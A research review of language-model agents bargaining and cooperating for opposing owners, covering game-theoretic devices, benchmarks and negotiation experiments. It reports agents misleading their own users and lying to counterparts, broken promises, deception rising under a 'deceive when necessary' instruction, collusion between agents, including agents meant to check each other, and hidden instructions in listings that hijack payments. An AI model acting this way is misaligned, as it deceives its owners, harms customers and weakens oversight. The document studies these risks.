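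The guarantee rests on two assumptions besides the binding commitment. The first is that no agent chooses an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, which is why the firms can ignore the chance that B leaves unprompted. The second, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, is that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. An agent trained on large sums or on particular words might play them differently, so an owner would be wise to test whether its agent behaves the same when a payoff of −9 becomes −2.

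In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the idea, each owner gives its agent altered payoffs to pursue. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses "renegotiation", in which programs work out what they would have done by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for both. According to *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone who designs rules for others can use the same reasoning to compare sets of rules without predicting which equilibrium people will reach.

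Zero-sum games have no safe improvements, but other games may have several. Some may favor A and others B, so the firms can still argue over which to adopt.

### Testing four devices on language models

All this theory assumes that agents find and follow the right strategy. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do. It covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

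The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.**
- **Public goods.** Three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who may keep the returns.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one takes business from the other.

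The researchers then added one of four devices. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, partners changed but could see each other's past moves. With mediation, players could let a mediator act for them under a public plan, such as cooperating if every player delegated and defecting otherwise. With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on each player's actions. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which to use.

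The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Device | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
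| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four devices can support full cooperation in equilibrium, at least when reputation includes earlier partners' records. The large differences between devices therefore come from how well the models used them. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every device. The gap between contracts and mediation exists partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. The gap closes once selection has made weaker models rare.

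The averages combine different results for individual models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude earned 56%, with a wide margin of error, and GPT-4o earned 45%. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An owner could therefore sign a contract that raises the group's total and still earn less than the other side.

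### Contracts that models write themselves

Wyse and colleagues gave models a harder task: negotiating terms in conversation and then playing under them. In their test, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each remaining chip, but scores nothing if they don't reach it.

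The players can promise to pay for each other's moves later. Without a contract, nothing enforces these promises, and the models broke 32% of them on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

The researchers tried three kinds of contract. One listed squares that each player would pay for, and software carried out the payments. Another, also enforced by software, transferred some of a player's points when that player reached the goal. The last kept the negotiation in ordinary English, and another language model judged whether the agreement covered each move. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

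| | No contract | Squares, by software | Points, by software | English, by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, share of maximum | 77% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| Both players reach the goal | 60% | 79% | 62% | 57% |
| Both beat what they could score alone (unequal boards) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 9% |

The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, so its errors don't explain why English contracts did badly. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both English and squares contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player. Models with a software contract more often detected the gap and traded for the rest, while those with an English contract tended to decline further trades, citing the agreement they already had.

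The last row covers the 40 boards on which the red player could finish alone and the blue player needed help. A deal that benefited both players was usually possible. Suppose red can score 70 alone and blue is one red chip short. If red gives blue the chip, red's score falls to 65 and blue's rises from 0 to 75. Any payment from blue of more than 5 points then leaves both better off than without a deal.

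The models rarely found such deals. Contracts about squares raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In about half of these contracts, both players promised to cover the same number of squares, although red needed much less help. A loyal agent for red should have asked for more or declined. Contracts about points were often one-sided instead, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one player was promised anything.

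The terms also depended on what the players knew. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and best route, red negotiated a net 12.9 points on unequal boards, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. Blue's owner would have been better served by an agent that didn't reveal its weak position.

These results come from small or older models, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type. Relying on promises also caused part of the failure. When players could swap chips immediately, both players beat their solo scores on 20% of the unequal boards without a contract and on 13–26% with one.

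### The same contract between two sellers

The fleets' contract becomes a cartel agreement between two sellers if "send data" is replaced with "price high". The numbers in the table stay the same. A penalty above 2 makes both sellers price high, and each earns 3 instead of 1 at their customers' expense. The cartel agreement is even easier to police than the fleets' version, because anyone can see a price.

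Competition law prohibits such a contract, so no court will collect the penalty. But some of these devices don't need a court. Two pricing programs that read each other's code could each set a high price only if the other will do the same. The sellers could also lock deposits into software that pays out automatically when one of them cuts its price.

Agents may not even need a joint agreement. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. These promises can keep prices high, even though they seem to favour customers. If both shops in the pricing game make this promise, a shop that lowers its price earns 1 instead of 5, because the other shop's price falls too and it keeps its customers. Advertising the high price is then never worse for either shop, and is better whenever the other shop also advertises it.

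In CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers charge $5, when competition would have brought the price down to $2. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude at others' expense. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of harmful collusion, such as between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. In their experiments, agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other, so the openness that makes agreements reliable could also make this kind of oversight less reliable.

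The fleets' contract also deserves scrutiny. Sharing pedestrians' locations with more cars makes pedestrians safer, but if the two largest fleets share data only with each other, a smaller rival may be unable to match their safety and may have to leave the market.

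## Language-model agents that bargain for opposing owners

An agent built on a language model can bargain in ordinary English, so two owners can use such agents without first agreeing on a contract or exchanging code. Researchers have had these agents haggle over prices, trade goods and form alliances. The results are easy to misread because an agent can seem cooperative in three ways. It can be agreeable (quick to give the other side what it asks for), it can be honest, or it can find joint gains (changes to a deal that leave both owners better off).

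### What a quick concession costs

In the earlier example of a machine sale, the seller's agent would accept as little as 100 and the buyer's agent would pay up to 140. Suppose the seller's agent opens at 138 and the buyer's at 102, and they move towards each other every round until they meet. If each moves by 2 per round, they meet at 120. If the buyer's agent moves by 7 per round and the seller's still moves by 2, they meet at 130.

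The seller could also add a guarantee that costs it 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer. If the buyer's agent asks for the guarantee and offers 7 more for it, both owners do better than they would at 120.

| What the buyer's agent does | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes as slowly as the seller's agent | 120 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Concedes quickly | 130 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
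| Concedes slowly and buys the guarantee | 127 | 23 | 23 | 46 |

The quick concession only moves 10 from the buyer to the seller. It would create a joint gain if the deal would otherwise have failed, or if bargaining used a lot of time or resources. Here it ends the bargaining after four rounds instead of nine, which might matter to two busy people but saves two programs very little.

An agent's honesty is separate from how readily it concedes. The buyer's agent could truthfully say what the guarantee is worth and still refuse to raise its offer, or it could concede quickly while lying about its limit.

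### Whether a stronger model gets a better price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, such as cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five budgets for the buyer, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while the older GPT-3.5 did worst overall. Among six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the larger ones got better prices in both roles. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller.

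A good price per sale didn't guarantee a high total profit. As a seller, o3 closed fewer deals than average, while GPT-4.1 combined good prices with more sales and earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. But in some tests the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the best result was no deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that agents sometimes sold below cost or spent more than the buyer's budget.

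Buyers' agents with large budgets also gave in sooner, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. This is an example of the second row of the table, because the owner pays more for the same product. The models are now old, and GPT-4o estimated the sellers' costs, so current agents may not show effects of the same size.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real owners and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then traded for a week without asking for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets,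 which had 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Unlike a better price, extra deals could benefit both sides. However, the market that counted had fewer deals than the other three, which averaged 199, even though two of those included Haiku agents. The stronger agents may have made trades that the weaker ones would otherwise have made.

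The owners barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. An owner with a weak agent may therefore see no reason to replace it. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and both models came from their employer, so strangers with more at stake might get different results.

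### Taking the first offer

An agent that bargains well can still serve its owner badly if it never compares sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor. The agents searched a list, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and several small open models.

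A customer gained the value of an order that met all their requirements, minus the price. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Customers gained less when the agents had to search for themselves.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this doesn't show that the older GPT-4o is a better shopper in general. The study compares how well each model shops and doesn't test a strong model against a weak one.

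All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why longer lists of results did harm. With a longer list, an agent is more likely to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer. The customer then gets a worse match, and a better business loses the sale. If most customers used such agents, businesses would have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

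### Trades that leave both sides better off

Haggling over a single price can't show whether agents find joint gains. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used a game in which groups of three people trade coloured chips. Each player values the colours differently and doesn't know the others' values. A player who values red chips more and one who values green chips more can both gain by swapping. The group's score is its total gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

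The 243 participants each played three games, with Gemini 2.5 Flash helping in a different role each time. As an advisor, it suggested moves. As a coach, it commented on moves the player had drafted. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who couldn't change the move. Players could turn down the help on any turn. The last column compares these groups with earlier groups that had no AI, whose average score was 0.537.

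| Role of the AI | Players who preferred it | Change in group score |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The other 21% preferred no AI. Many who chose the advisor liked keeping control, but only the delegate seemed to help the group much.

The paper's abstract calls the delegate's effect significant, but it isn't after the researchers correct for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). The size of the effect is also suspicious. It implies a score of about 0.62 for groups with a delegate, while three AI agents playing without people scored only 0.595. Since players let the delegate make fewer than half of their offers, its skill alone can hardly explain the result. The delegate also had a practical advantage, because the AI took about 11 of the 60 seconds players had to make an offer, which left less time to read its advice.

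The individual trades are better evidence that the AI found joint gains. In games with an advisor, trades that players proposed with the AI's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades they proposed alone. When players changed the advisor's suggestion, they made the trade smaller more often than larger.

The delegates don't seem to have enriched their owners at other players' expense. Players who never used a delegate to make offers gained slightly more on average than those who did. But they had chosen to make their own offers, so they may have been better players to begin with.

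An agent can win more for its owner without being better at finding joint gains. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that could consult their user during a negotiation with agents that had only the user's written preferences. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Qwen and DeepSeek. In each negotiation, both sides used the same model, and at most one side had a user, whom another language model played.

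Having a user raised that side's payoff by 13.7% on average, but the effect varied greatly between games.

| Game | Effect of having a user |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on the price of one item | +35.8% |
| Splitting $100 | +25.9% |
| Dividing food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

In the first two games, one side can improve on a deal only by taking more from the other. In the last two, the sides value the items differently, so both can gain from a clever division. The users apparently made their agents better at taking a larger share but not at finding those divisions, though the payoffs cover only the side with the user and so don't measure the joint gain directly. The models in CT-Bench also rarely found deals that helped both players.

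The gain depended on what the user said. It disappeared when the user replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". It was 7.0%, about half the full effect, when the user gave real guidance at the start and neutral replies after that.

### False statements and broken promises

Pan and colleagues also had a language model check the transcripts for false claims, invented deadlines and offers that the rules didn't allow. Agents did at least one of these things to the other side in 2.6% of negotiations without a user and 5.5% of those with one. In most cases, an agent misstated something about the negotiation, such as the size of a concession, and many of the cases may have been mistakes rather than lies.

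Agents with a user also misrepresented how flexible the user was. They presented a preference as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. One agent told the other side that a target was "non-negotiable", although its user had called the target "not a hard minimum".

Agents misled their own users in 14.3% of the negotiations, which is more worrying for owners. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so independent human checks would make the comparison between companies more convincing.

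None of this behaviour was associated with higher payoffs, so even an owner who would tolerate some dishonesty for a better deal had no apparent reason to accept it.

Deception may be more useful in a longer game with several players. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which four players fight over territory on a map, much as in the board game Risk. The first to conquer its two secret target regions wins. Players can privately promise to share information, send each other troops or not attack, but the rules don't enforce these promises. Forty people played 82 games, with one person facing three models in each game, drawn from a set of six from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions.

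People won 41.5% of their games. An average model in the same position won 22.0%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. People promised to send troops about 6 times per 100 deals, compared with 38 times for the average model. They accepted the first proposal 56% of the time, compared with 68% for the average model and 80% for Gemini. The paper gives two figures for how often people's negotiations ended in a deal, 73.5% and 83.5%, both well below the models' 94%. The models were more agreeable, but in a game with one winner, helping an opponent lowers a player's own chance of winning unless it brings something in return.

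The abstract also describes people as significantly less reliable than models. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only the difference between people and Gemini, which kept 77.7%, was statistically significant.

Yet Gemini, judging by its written reasoning, also sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the average model. So an agent that usually keeps its agreements may still lie about its plans, and a counterpart who checks only whether it keeps them would miss the lies.

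### Changing how an agent bargains

The easiest way to change an agent's disposition is to give it a different instruction. O'Neill and colleagues tested three instructions, each from 162 starting positions.

| Added instruction | Games won | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% | Accepted 51% of first proposals instead of 68% |
| Seek more support | 30.9% | Got 56 promises of troops per 100 deals instead of 29 |
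| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deceived in 83% of negotiations instead of 21%, kept 62% of agreements instead of 71% |

Each improvement would have fallen just short of the usual standard of significance if the researchers had corrected for testing three instructions, as *Choose Your Agent* did for its three roles. However, all three instructions led to improvements, and the changes in behaviour are much clearer. Every extra win is also a loss for another player.

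The agent that bargained harder still reached a deal in 95% of its negotiations, about the same as before. The other agents evidently accepted worse terms when they could have walked away, so their agreeableness made them exploitable. They had no instructions for dealing with a tough or dishonest partner. A deceptive agent might do worse against opponents that remembered it from earlier games.

Instructions don't always improve an agent's results. In Anthropic's market, some employees told their agents to negotiate aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these employees had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the researchers found no significant effect on prices. The aggressive agents also didn't pay less as buyers or sell more often. The results might differ from those of the board game because the employees wrote their own instructions, while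 the board-game researchers targeted weaknesses they had already found in the models.

An owner can also give an agent a persona, such as a warm or a domineering negotiator. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which agents followed prompts submitted by entrants. GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised dominance, from 0 to 100. Agents with more dominant prompts tended to claim more for themselves when they reached a deal, but they weren't necessarily more likely to reach one or to create value for both sides. The entrants chose their own prompts, so other differences between the prompts could explain part of the pattern.

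Further training can also change an agent's disposition, and how it changes depends on the training partner. Tran and Yu trained small pricing models, which learned to match price cuts if their partner kept undercutting them, but not if it played tit-for-tat.

### Whether cooperation survives pressure

An owner who tells an agent to be selfish should want it to stop conceding quickly but keep looking for joint gains. In the machine example, conceding quickly costs the buyer 10, while asking for the guarantee earns the buyer 3. If a selfish instruction removes both habits, the owner loses money as well.

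In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tested what happens when users push models to be less fair to other people. Seven models wrote statements for one side of each of ten invented local disputes, such as one over a homeless shelter or a bike lane. Like agents that bargain, the models had to weigh their user's wishes against the other side's interests, though the task wasn't bargaining.

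In the basic version, the user wanted a strong statement that was open about another group's main concern. In the pressured version, the user wanted the sharpest framing, short caveats and less space for opponents. A language model then scored the statements from 1 to 5. Statements from the pressured version scored 1.67 points lower on preserving opponents' concerns and 1.17 points higher on helping to manipulate people.

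The researchers then added a standing instruction to consider everyone affected, keep opposing concerns in view and replace manipulation with honest advocacy. Under pressure, GPT-5.4's score for preserving concerns had dropped from 5.0 to 3.2, and its score for manipulation had risen from 1.0 to 2.1. With the instruction, these scores improved to 4.4 and 1.3. The instruction helped the small open models Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B less.

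The models responded differently to a more blatant request, which was to make it sound as if all reasonable people already agreed. Claude Haiku always refused or suggested something more honest, GPT-5.4 did so 70% of the time, and Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B never did. This test alone would not have shown how much Claude Haiku gave way to the subtler request.

Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models, and the main judge was itself a Claude model. A lower score for preserving opponents' concerns could also reflect either honest advocacy or leaving out facts to mislead people, and owners should distinguish the two. The user in the pressured version openly asked for less space for opponents, and an honest advocate may agree to that, just as an agent may keep a seller's lowest price private.

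In that experiment the pressure came from the agent's own user. Bansal and colleagues tested pressure from the other side by letting some businesses cheat. These businesses advertised fake awards or reviews, or hid text in their descriptions that looked like an instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of the tricks, and the hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the cheating business. But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that accepted the first proposal every time in some tests. An agent that resists these tricks could therefore still overpay because it doesn't wait for a second offer.
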